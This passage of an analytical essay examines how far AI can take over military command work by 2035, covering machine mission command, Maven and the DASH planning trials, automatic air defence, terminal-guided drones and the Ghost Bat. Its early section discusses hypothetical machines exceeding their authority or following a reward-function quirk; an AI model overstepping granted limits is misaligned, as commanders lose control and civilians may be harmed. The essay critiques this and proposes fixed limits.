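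McDowell and colleagues imagine planning software that takes instructions in ordinary language. Staff could state an objective, correct a plan by asking for an approach from the opposite direction, or set a limit such as staying 800 to 1,000 metres above mountain terrain. The software would immediately adjust the plan and show the new risks and benefits, so staff could check how it had interpreted their instructions. McDowell and colleagues illustrate this vision with accounts by fictional soldiers and report no test of it.

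Armies repeat orders, reword them and convey them in several forms, which helps people under stress reach the same understanding. Attempts to introduce advanced technology often focus on replacing these habits, which look inefficient. A language model could preserve them by restating an order in new words and asking about its gaps: "You want at least ten trucks there by 05:00. Does it matter which ten?"

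Even a good restatement proves little if one program produces it and another controls the trucks. The language model could paraphrase the intent perfectly while the controller went on counting trucks. The backbrief is useful only if it comes from the software that will make the decisions, or if staff check it against that software's behaviour in simulation.

### Whether machines can work under mission command

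One view is that machines allow only prescriptive command, because people have to write down every limit. Devitt's account gives this view some support. She expects orders for autonomous systems to detail many more options and decision paths than orders for people, who can interpret a brief order and carry it out. The convoy case also supports this view, since the machine went wrong over something its instructions left out.

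In a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, Bunker judged that machines could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust. He answered "yes and no" on whether shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative could apply to them. Hepworth and colleagues disagree and change those four answers to "yes", provided that initiative stays within bounds and understanding means a working model of the mission. They rely on recent advances in AI, a literature review and the evacuation story, which offer little support for so large a change. They also concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, and that a machine's understanding has no agreed definition or measure.

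Advocates of prescriptive command nevertheless go too far when they claim that every limit must be explicit. Commanders do not write down every limit for human subordinates. Under Australian doctrine, they should give inexperienced teams more detail and keep tighter control where trust is low. A machine could likewise start with long, restrictive orders and receive shorter ones as its record improved. Human subordinates also misread orders, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes such misalignment as primarily a problem between humans.

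The more serious difficulty is that initiative and disobedience can look the same from outside. The evacuation vehicle exceeded what its writers regarded as its authority, but they count this as initiative because it served the purpose and the commander approved. Shelling a farmhouse to open a shorter route could also have been justified as saving the soldier's life. A system free to interpret its orders needs to judge which of its limits the commander would want it to relax.

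Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to predict every action of such a system. They instead propose shaping its choices through constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and doctrinal factors a commander would weigh.

Another of their imagined cases suggests that a machine's preferences can go wrong without anyone noticing. A driverless supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. Soldiers could easily mistake this for loyalty. The quirk is harmless in a supply vehicle, but in an armed one a similar fault could determine which limit the machine relaxes.

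Commanders could lower the risk by deciding beforehand which limits a machine may relax. The convoy's controller might be allowed to leave its one-kilometre corridor if the link failed and the purpose required it, but never to fire near an occupied house. A separate safety device that the controller could not override could lock the weapons near such houses. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* likewise calls for abort criteria, means of intervention and a clear division of authority between humans and machines.

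Command would then be prescriptive about the use of force and closer to mission command about routes and timing. Someone would still have to decide before departure which limits are strict and which are flexible, when it may be hard to tell which ones matter. For example, the edge of a corridor may seem like a minor limit, but leaving the corridor to reach a ford could take the machine across a border.

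## Machines that prepare decisions in headquarters

A staff officer and an engineer had to turn the convoy commander's three sentences into instructions. Most decisions at the operational level depend on similar staff work. Officers gather reports, build a picture of the situation, draft options and compare them. The commander chooses one, and the staff write the orders. Armed forces increasingly use decision-support systems for this work, software that offers assessments or options a person may accept or reject.

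Most of the public evidence comes from American forces and concerns targeting, which means choosing what to strike and with which weapon. Operational headquarters do a lot of targeting, but their distinctive job is planning campaigns, and there is much less evidence about software for that.

### The staff process in 2026

Staffs spend much of their time handling data. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe US Army planners who collect and filter information by hand, use systems that don't share data, and reformat numerous spreadsheets and documents. The main American attempt to reduce this work is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the US military. The system grew out of a Pentagon project, begun in 2017, to bring AI to military users. It shows information on one map that analysts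 used to look up on several systems.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Maven, estimated that analysts previously spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The estimate, which appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, is rough, and Cukor has reason to favour the new system. By 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding Maven data from 179 sources. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has since replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. People still decide what information the commander needs, and units still have to report things that sensors can't measure, such as how tired the troops are.

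Image-recognition models search satellite and drone footage and draw a yellow box around each possible target, which analysts then confirm or reject. Matei and Reed cite public reports that processing satellite images for a strike recommendation once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute. People also have to notice when the models get worse. Probasco (2024) gives an example in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Soldiers told Probasco that changing weather had degraded one algorithm and that they had worked with its developers to improve it.

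For a single strike, Maven can propose and rank aircraft or other weapons that could reach the target, and a user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Staff officers have to account for considerations that are harder to measure, such as whether a strike would offend an ally. For broader plans, language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action, according to a former technology chief of the Maven programme. Palantir demonstrated something similar in 2023, but the scenario illustrated features the company was still planning.

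A person makes the choice. Maven passes a strike request up the chain of command for approval and then on to the unit that will fire, so nobody has to retype it. CSIS lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities but gives no example of the software writing an order for a whole campaign.

### What the DASH trials tested

The US Air Force has tested software that drafts options in a series of two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), held in Las Vegas since April 2025. The participants are battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and match them to tasks.

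In the DASH-2 trial in summer 2025, six companies and an Air Force software team built tools for matching a weapon and the aircraft carrying it to a target. The developers watched crews do the job unaided, and then crews with the tools competed against crews without them. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the trials, gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about 8 seconds, while the people took 16 minutes to produce three. However, not all of the software's options would have worked. Claude gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon when the target was under cloud.

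The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, described the same trial more favourably. It reported that the machines were as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options as the human teams, whereas Claude's figures come to about three times as many. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and officials estimated that a single adjustment would have raised the share above 90 per cent.

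DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with harder problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting. Seven teams of developers, six from industry and one from the Air Force, took part along with American, Canadian and British operators. The figures repeated in the press come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force release by Henley.

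| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Draft a sequence of actions for a wider problem |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Less than a minute |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality of the software's options | On par with people's, according to the Pentagon | 97 per cent viable and tactically valid, for the best tool |
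| Quality of people's options | No separate figure | 48 per cent viable and tactically valid |

The most striking result, 97 against 48 per cent, compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. A fair comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Henley doesn't give the other tools' results or the numbers of operators, problems or options, and she doesn't identify the judges or explain how they defined "viable". The Air Force ran the programme and, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), also evaluated the results.

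Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems. Most knew air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved space, cyber or naval forces. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and weapons data they normally used, because approving new software for the real ones might have taken months.

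People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and tables of weapons data. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best software retained everything. But the company with the 97 per cent score had first adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages for its tool. In a war, someone would have to keep doing this as new reports came in.

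The trial also did little to test the weakness that Claude described in the DASH-2 tools. Its simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. It is unclear whether the tools would still have picked an infrared weapon for a target under cloud.

Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. He also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting options is only one of 13 steps in his team's model for reaching a plan that a force can execute. One American lieutenant called some of the drafts "80% solutions" and a good foundation, which is probably the best summary of the trial. Software can give a hurried and inexperienced crew a usable first draft in about a minute. That would be valuable in a headquarters even if experienced planners wrote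 better plans than the crews in Las Vegas did.

Later trials have combined the separate tools. In 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment called MASH. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions, but the Air Force was still analysing the data in July.

### Maven's twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven comes from Probasco's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". That operation was the American-led war that began with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps helped develop Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice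 targets.

The comparison is between an exercise and a war. Probasco based her study on interviews and a visit to one exercise, and she does not explain how "performance" was measured, whether by targets per hour, accuracy or time to strike. Her wording suggests that the 2,000 may include people who supported the cell, while the 20 are only those inside it. Later writers have dropped these distinctions. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, for example, refers to a "2,000-person cell".

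The figure of 20 also leaves out the people who make the software work. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped the corps develop Maven. They revised it in 90-day cycles, with developers working alongside soldiers at exercises, so some of the labour had moved from the headquarters to contractors. A large reduction in staff is still believable because finding, copying and forwarding data by hand took so many people, but a force could not use the hundredfold ratio to plan its headquarters.

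Maven had a much larger test in the 2026 war against Iran. CSIS reports that the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. Terrill cites officials who put the figure at more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days. The first day was far above the resulting average of about 340 a day, probably in part because a force that chooses when to start a war can prepare many targets beforehand.

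*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that Maven brought senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. The claim fits what the software does. The officials' totals of targets struck are good evidence that a headquarters can process targets faster with Maven. They don't show whether it chooses targets better, because they leave out how many the software found first, how many recommendations people rejected, and how many strikes hit the wrong thing.

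Even so, use of Maven has spread quickly. The Pentagon counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March the deputy secretary of defense ordered officials to make it a permanent programme with its own line in the budget. The Marine Corps had limited it to certain units and one secret network, but in October opened it to all its commands, including the reserves. Stanley has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

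### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine has used a comparable system, DELTA, across its armed forces during a long war. DELTA began as a digital map and now includes software that detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once. According to Matei and Reed, it worked with 15 command systems from ten countries at a NATO exercise in July 2024.

The Russian counterpart is Svod, which combines data from drones, other sensors and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an essay from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, refers to its "reported roll out" and relies on outside analysts for the details. The analysts link Svod to Russian officers' failure to make timely decisions in individual engagements. One analyst, Kateryna Bondar, considers it less centralised than the systems the United States and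 other Western countries have tried to build. Svod is meant for the tactical level, so even a complete roll-out would reveal little about how Russia plans campaigns. How many units have Svod and how well it works are not publicly established.

The evidence for China is thinner. Kahn and colleagues list it, with Russia and the United States, among the powers experimenting with decision-support systems in their command structures. Experiments don't show that staffs use such systems every day, and Kahn and colleagues judge that most such military systems anywhere are still in research and development. The Chinese case therefore isn't evidence that operational headquarters will be automated by 2035, although fear of Chinese automation may well lead other countries to automate theirs.

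### How advice becomes a decision

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 options per problem. With three minutes per problem, a person reading them all would have 0.6 seconds for each. Nearly all the options therefore have to be discarded before anyone chooses, and if software does this, its ranking rule largely determines the decision.

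Suppose an enemy ammunition convoy has stopped beside a town's waterworks. Software that pairs targets with weapons lists four aircraft that could destroy it, with the fastest at the top. Waiting until the trucks drive on after dark may be the best course, but it isn't on the list because it isn't a pairing. An officer can still suggest waiting, but has to think of it unprompted while looking at a screen that shows four ways to strike now. Annett and Giordano warn about this narrowing of choice. Training may reduce the effect, since West Point cadets in an experiment by Kahn and colleagues were less prone to over-reliance than members of the public.

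Faster drafting can ease this problem or make it worse, depending on how a headquarters uses the time saved. In DASH-3, people took about 19 minutes to draft options and the software took less than one. A headquarters that kept to the old timetable would gain about 18 minutes to check the drafts and look for what they missed. If its commander instead demanded a decision every three minutes, the staff would have about two minutes for the same work. Armed forces buy these tools largely to act faster than an enemy, so they are likely to use at least some of the extra time to make decisions sooner. US Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

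The war in Gaza shows how hard it is to find out what people do in such short intervals. Project Ploughshares repeats reports that some Israeli targeting decisions took as little as 20 seconds and that the human reviewer often checked only whether the person was male. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much confidence in an identification Israeli commanders had decided to require. If they are right, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders set that threshold, and an observer watching the operators would have missed it.

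Software can also change which person decides. A general who can see every platoon's situation on a screen may be tempted to direct the platoons. Matei and Reed warn of this and want systems that send commanders at each level only the information they need. Their proposal would preserve mission command, but the software would also determine what each commander doesn't see.

### What holds automation back

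Scattered data is the most persistent obstacle. Stanley says that the Pentagon is very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its logistics and supply chains, including those for parts the government hasn't yet bought. This is a serious limit at the operational level. A targeting tool needs data on which aircraft can reach a radar tonight, while a campaign planner needs to know whether there will be enough missiles in three months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider effort to connect the forces' sensors and commanders. It also criticised restrictive data rules and duplicated work among the services.

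Security requirements slow the adoption of AI in headquarters. The Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and James Mazol, a senior research official, calls the shortage of secure computing one of its biggest challenges. New software also needs security approval before it can run on military networks. Approval can take up to 18 months, according to *Cameron Stanley*, Executive Gov's profile of the Pentagon's AI chief, though officials are trying to shorten the process. A company that revises its tool every 90 days could produce six versions in 18 months.

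Some obstacles are about authority, and better software won't remove them. Air battle managers have no authority to launch space or cyber operations, as Ohlund explained in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026). They can only prepare the information. A tool might take ten seconds to propose that a cyber unit disable a radar before the bombers arrive, but someone in another headquarters would still have to agree to the plan before it could go ahead.

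Staff culture seems to be changing faster than these arrangements. In 2025 a senior Pentagon official said that fewer than 2 per cent of the department's three million personnel, or fewer than 60,000 people, used any AI in their jobs. Maven alone now has twice that many users, although having an account shows only modest acceptance. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than software that only answers questions.

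Cukor found that Maven needed constant revision, and remarked that "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition." The corps succeeded partly because its contracts set goals instead of fixed requirements. Maven's new status as a permanent programme brings steady funding, but it also ties headquarters more closely to one supplier. The danger of this dependence became obvious in 2026, when the Pentagon fell into a dispute with Anthropic, the AI company that supplied Maven's language models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models within six months, and Anthropic went to court.

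Replacing a model in the middle of a war takes technical work, and staff officers who have learned where the old model tends to go wrong must also learn where the new one does. The Air Force is trying to avoid depending on one supplier. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reported in September 2026 that government-owned software let competing companies' tools run in one test environment during a DASH trial.

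### The operational level by 2035

The less ambitious half of the Australian forecast has already come true for American forces, whose operational headquarters used AI throughout the war with Iran. It is plausible that targeting will be "highly automated" well before 2035. Software already handles most of the steps from a drone image to a strike request, while people mainly confirm labels, add what the data leaves out and give approval. The DASH-2 tools were built in two weeks, so their mistakes in 2025 are weak evidence of what such tools will be able to do in 2035.

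Campaign planning is a harder case because developers have much less to learn from. A strike on a radar usually shows within hours whether the choice of weapon was right. If a commander spends a month's missiles on airfields and spares the ports, the result may take weeks to appear, and nobody sees what the other choice would have produced. Simulated campaigns can supply more examples, but they contain their designers' assumptions about how an enemy will respond. Software may still write excellent campaign plans by 2035, but a headquarters would have trouble proving that they were excellent. The 97 per cent figure from DASH-3 doesn't help, because the judges there assessed drafts for problems that crews had an hour to solve.

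Headquarters will most likely have smaller staffs, with software drafting nearly everything and people approving many more decisions than they do now. The commander would still formally make every choice, but from options the software had selected. Many operational decisions can wait an hour, unlike those of a destroyer captain facing a missile. Commanders could use that time to have a few officers draft an option of their own before looking at the software's list, at least when a decision will commit forces for days. This would give up some of the speed and staff savings that made the software attractive, and a headquarters that has already cut its planners may have no one left to do it.

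## Machines that carry out decisions at the tactical level

Forces automate the execution of decisions because the action is too fast for people, or because an enemy has jammed the link to the person who would have acted. A crew facing a missile has no slower manual method to use instead, and neither does a drone pilot whose screen has gone blank. Headquarters, by contrast, automate planning mainly to save labour and time, and if the software fails, officers can still do most of the work by hand, though more slowly.

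Jamming is a weaker reason than human reaction time for giving machines more decisions, because engineers can sometimes get around jamming without doing so, but they cannot do the same for human reaction time. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, by West, Keene and colleagues, describes a NATO exercise in which jamming cut the radio control of a unit's robotic vehicles. Overnight, technicians fitted radios that used other frequencies and an optical link that the jammers could not affect. Drone pilots in Ukraine have avoided jamming in a similar way, by trailing a thin optical fibre behind the aircraft.

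### One cycle in the electromagnetic spectrum

The Australian Defence Force chose control of the electromagnetic spectrum as its example of work for a machine controller, but did not describe how the controller would do it. In the hypothetical case below, a controller protects a transport ship and a frigate with the help of two aircraft. The commander has ordered it to give the transport priority and never to interfere with the frigate's missile-defence radar.

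1. A receiver on one aircraft picks up radar pulses among thousands of other signals, and software sorts them by frequency, timing and direction.
2. The software compares the pattern with a library of known radars. The best match is a missile-guidance radar that has stopped searching and started tracking the transport.
3. The controller can drown the radar in noise, feed it false echoes or tell the transport to stop transmitting. Noise would spill into the frigate's frequencies, so it chooses false echoes.
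4. It gives the job to the better-placed aircraft and warns the frigate which frequencies to avoid.
5. The enemy radar jumps to a new frequency, and the cycle begins again.

If the radar jumps every 10 milliseconds, it jumps 25 times in the quarter of a second that a person needs to react to a light. Nobody can approve the third step at that speed, so a human only starts the loop. Over a minute or two, though, an officer could see that the false echoes were failing and change the priorities. A person can therefore be on the loop for the controller's general approach but cannot intervene in its individual actions.

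The frigate's crew must be able to predict which of their own frequencies will become unusable, and for how long. False echoes that fool the enemy but blank the frigate's radar for two seconds could make the ship miss its chance to shoot. This case also demands the most trust, because the machine directs other units' transmitters as well as its own.

Most automation now in use or on trial is narrower and runs a single weapon or aircraft. The three kinds below differ in how much the machine decides after a person's last input.

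| System | Last human input | What the machine then decides | Degree of human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence in automatic mode | The crew set conditions for firing and switch the mode on | Which objects meet the conditions, and when to fire | On the loop, if there is time to intervene |
| Attack drone that has lost its link | The pilot marks a target on the screen | How to steer, and whether it is still looking at the same target | Human starts the loop |
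| MQ-28A Ghost Bat, in its weapon tests | An operator authorises the shot | Little beyond releasing the weapon and flying on | In the loop |

### Air defence in automatic mode

Ships and ground batteries have had automatic modes for decades. In the less automated modes, software tracks objects and recommends targets, and a person fires. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets conditions the crew has set, such as speed, height, direction and the absence of a friendly identification signal, unless someone stops it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 as a last defence against missiles, can search for, track and fire at targets by itself.

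Simple arithmetic shows why crews accept this. Because the earth curves, a radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 900 metres a second, the missile arrives in 31 seconds. Suppose that the ship's interceptors fly at the same speed, must meet the missile at least two kilometres from the ship, and succeed 70 per cent of the time. If software fires the first interceptor four seconds after detection, there is time to check whether it missed and launch a second, so the missile has a 9 per cent chance of getting through. If an officer spends another 15 seconds checking before the first launch, a second interceptor would meet the missile too close to the ship, so the missile's chance of getting through rises to 30 per cent.

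The crew could fire two interceptors at once after the check, which would bring the risk back to 9 per cent. But they would then use two interceptors for every incoming missile instead of an average of 1.3, and a ship cannot reload quickly in a fight. Cheap drones make the problem worse because they can attack in large enough numbers to use up a ship's interceptors. For this reason, Davis (2025), in *Aligning for advantage*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, wants Australia to spend more on electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

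In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea, leaving the crew five or six seconds to respond. Navies seldom disclose which mode a ship was in, so there is little public evidence of how often air defences fired without a person's approval in the fighting of 2025 and 2026. Australia has meanwhile bought a missile with a longer range. The Chief of the Defence Force said in an August 2026 speech that the Navy's surface warships now had the Standard Missile 6, an advanced anti-air missile (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

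A friendly pilot returning to the ship must know which speeds, heights and approach routes count as hostile under the firing rule, and whether the automatic mode is on. The pilot may not know this, even when the rule is perfectly predictable to the crew who wrote it. A damaged aircraft returning fast, low and without a working identification signal may fit the description of a missile, and American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

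### Drones that finish an attack without a link

A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. The video often fails near the target, where jamming is strongest and hills or buildings can block a low-flying drone's radio signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the picture is still good. Software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link is lost.

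After the pilot chooses a target, the software still has to judge whether it is looking at the same vehicle. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. In that time a targeted truck may drive behind a house and an ambulance may come out on the other side, and no one can call the drone back. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target leaves a much larger decision to the machine, but there is little evidence that anyone uses such drones routinely.

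Ukraine has used terminal guidance in combat. Kateryna Bondar, the analyst who studied Russia's Svod, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about seven drones for each hit without the guidance and between one and two with it. The estimate is rough and does not come from a controlled trial, and units may save the better drones for easier targets, which would exaggerate the improvement. Even half that improvement would make armies want the guidance.

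Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, is the best-known case, and people often overstate how autonomous it was. The Chief of the Defence Force cited it in his speech as a success for uncrewed systems, saying that 117 drones, each worth less than US$1,000, damaged or destroyed a third of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. Those figures follow Ukraine's claims, and American officials counted fewer aircraft hit. Ukraine's security service said some drones switched to AI guidance along a planned route when they lost their signal. But President Zelensky said the operation had as many operators as drones, so the software was a backup for pilots and did not reduce the number needed.

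Soldiers near the target have to predict what a drone will do when its guidance fails. It might climb and search again, fly straight on, land or blow itself up. If it may search again, they also need to know how far it will search and whether it could mistake their own vehicle for the target. An infantry section waiting to cross a road can work around a drone that always explodes or lands within a known distance much more easily than one that might come back.

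### Aircraft that fly with crewed ones

Australia's main project in this field is the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, a pilotless jet that Boeing designed in Australia to accompany crewed aircraft. Air forces call such machines collaborative combat aircraft. In a June 2025 test, an E-7A airborne radar aircraft controlled two Ghost Bats on a mission against a simulated target (The Aviationist, *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone*, 2025).

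A live shot followed over the Woomera range in South Australia, and the government announced it in December 2025. Boeing (2025) called it an "autonomous weapon engagement". The Ghost Bat flew and manoeuvred by itself, but it neither found the target nor made the decision to fire. According to Boeing, the Ghost Bat, an E-7A and a crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet took off from separate places, and an operator aboard the E-7A took custody of the Ghost Bat. The Super Hornet found and tracked the target, a jet-powered drone, and all three aircraft shared the data. The Ghost Bat then adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and destroyed the target with an AIM-120 missile.

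The Australian Department of Defence (2025) said the Ghost Bat was one of the first aircraft of its kind to hit an airborne target with a live weapon. Wing Commander Phillip Parsons, who led the Air Force detachment, said the team had gone from idea to shot in nine months. That is fast for a military aircraft, so the current division of labour between humans and the aircraft is a poor guide to what it could do in 2035.

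A second weapon test, announced on 1 December 2026, gave the aircraft more to do. *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that the Ghost Bat flew to a suitable release point off California while reducing its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator on the ground then authorised it to drop a small guided bomb, and the aircraft landed by itself. Boeing did not disclose when the test took place. It also did not disclose whether the bomb hit, according to UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*.

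Between the two announcements, the aircraft took part in Valiant Shield, a multinational exercise in the western Pacific, from 22 June to 1 July 2026. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* reports that the MQ-28 flew with F-35s, F-15s and several kinds of radar and electronic-warfare aircraft, among others. Before the exercise, the US Air Force said that a human operator would stay involved in critical decisions.

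The American programme is larger and at about the same stage. The US Air Force plans to buy more than 150 collaborative combat aircraft before the end of the decade, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). Anduril's YFQ-44A fired a missile in July 2026, and General Atomics' YFQ-42A did so in November. The November target was digital, so the test showed that the aircraft could carry and launch the weapon, but showed little about whether it could win a fight. All these results come from tests and exercises, and no public report describes any of the three types firing in combat.

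Keeping an operator in the loop also limits how useful the aircraft are. *Megtörtént a nagy áttörés az amerikai teszten* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, points out that if each aircraft needs a dedicated person watching it from the ground, the work has only moved from the cockpit to the control station. An air force that wants many aircraft for each operator will have to let the aircraft do more between authorisations. It will also have to decide what they may do when jamming blocks the next authorisation.

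The Super Hornet crew must be able to predict how close the Ghost Bat will come when it repositions, and which way it will turn if its link fails. They also need to know whether permission to fire remains valid after the link is lost, because they might recognise a target as friendly after the E-7A has authorised the shot and the link has dropped. Permission could expire after a few seconds, which would make the aircraft safer but easier to defeat by jamming. Boeing's account of the Woomera trial leaves out which rule the Ghost Bat followed.

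### Conditions that the training data left out

Terminal guidance and other image-recognition software usually learn from labelled examples. Engineers show a model thousands of pictures marked "tank" or "truck" and adjust it until it makes few mistakes. This works if the examples resemble the images the model will process in the field. West and colleagues, writing for the Australian Army's research centre, warn that they rarely do in war, where data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading.

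West and colleagues' plainest example comes from a US training exercise. Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file, because the model had not been trained on people moving like that. They argue that the trick would have failed on later days if the system had been designed for rapid updates, since technicians would have retrained the model on the missed detections. This is too optimistic, because the organisers of an exercise know whom the system missed, while a force at war learns of a miss only if someone else saw the intruder or if the damage reveals it. An enemy who finds a good trick also has good reason to save it for an important attack.

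Terrain and weather can do the same harm without an enemy. The Chief of the Defence Force urged Australia to learn from Ukraine's drones but acknowledged that its environment is "markedly different". A model trained on armoured vehicles in Ukrainian fields has also learned something about snow, mud and tree lines, and may do badly with landing craft off a mangrove coast in monsoon rain. Australia can buy software proven in combat elsewhere, but its forces would have to gather their own images before a war to find out how well the software works in their environment.

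### Changing machines between fights

Ukrainian soldiers and volunteer technicians have repaired such failures quickly. In mid-2022, according to West and colleagues, Russian troops adopted new camouflage and decoys that confused the software on Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Soldiers sent fresh images to the volunteers, who retrained the model and patched the drones within days. The Chief of the Defence Force, citing an article in *The Strategist*, said that the time before a battlefield technology needed replacing fell from about seven months in 2022 to between four and six weeks in 2025.

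West and colleagues want the Australian Army to be able to create, test and distribute an update to its machines within 24 to 72 hours. They think machines that adapt during an engagement are unrealistic with current technology, so people would make the changes between engagements. A deployable team of AI technicians, robotics engineers and software specialists would collect data from the machines, retrain the models and test them in simulation. Commanders would approve limits beforehand, such as which types of model and mission settings the team may change, so the team would not need a new certification for each update.

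The Australian Defence Force has no such teams and no uniformed specialists to staff them, and its units often cannot get usable data out of their own machines. Software changes usually go through the manufacturer or a lengthy approval process, and no one in the field has authority under doctrine to make them. West and colleagues point out that mission command lets soldiers change their tactics but not their equipment. The force does have one working precedent, a joint electronic warfare unit that regularly sends new threat data to deployed aircraft.

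Jamming complicates the plan, because a force that cannot reach its machines cannot update them. The machines that are cut off most need good judgement, but they would be running the oldest software. West and colleagues propose updates small enough to send over a poor connection, which would help only if some connection remains. Otherwise the update has to wait until the machine returns.

Fast updates also make machines harder to predict. At one update every 72 hours, a section on a six-week deployment would work beside 14 versions of the same drone. If one unit's drones have the latest patch and its neighbour's do not, two identical-looking machines may treat the same vehicle differently. West and colleagues want central standards to prevent such inconsistent configurations. Another precaution would be to limit which parts of the software can change. Every night, technicians could retrain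 the part that recognises camouflage but leave alone the rules for what a drone does when it loses its target, because nearby soldiers need to remember those rules.

### The tactical level by 2035

Davis imagines an Australian operation in 2035 in which Ghost Bats scout, jam and strike beside an F-35, while uncrewed submarines converge on an intruder, coordinated by machines under human supervision. Individual parts of this operation exist, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the coordination. The nearest Australian equivalent, the Woomera trial, involved three aircraft, and an operator in the E-7A held control.

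The number of aircraft is another constraint. The government committed about A$1.4 billion in December 2025 to make the Ghost Bat operational, and *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reports that the Air Force is on track to have ten operational aircraft by 2028. Davis criticises this reliance on a few complex machines and wants large numbers of cheap ones. If Australia adopts his approach, automation will probably go further, because a small defence force could not provide a pilot for each drone, as Ukraine did in Operation Spiderweb.

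Missile defence, jamming and the last seconds of a drone attack will therefore probably be highly automated by 2035, and in some forces they already are. Whether machines will direct other units at the tactical level, as the Australian concept intends, is much less certain. The two are easy to confuse because a ship may have a dozen automatic functions and still depend on an officer to decide which to use, when, and alongside which other units.

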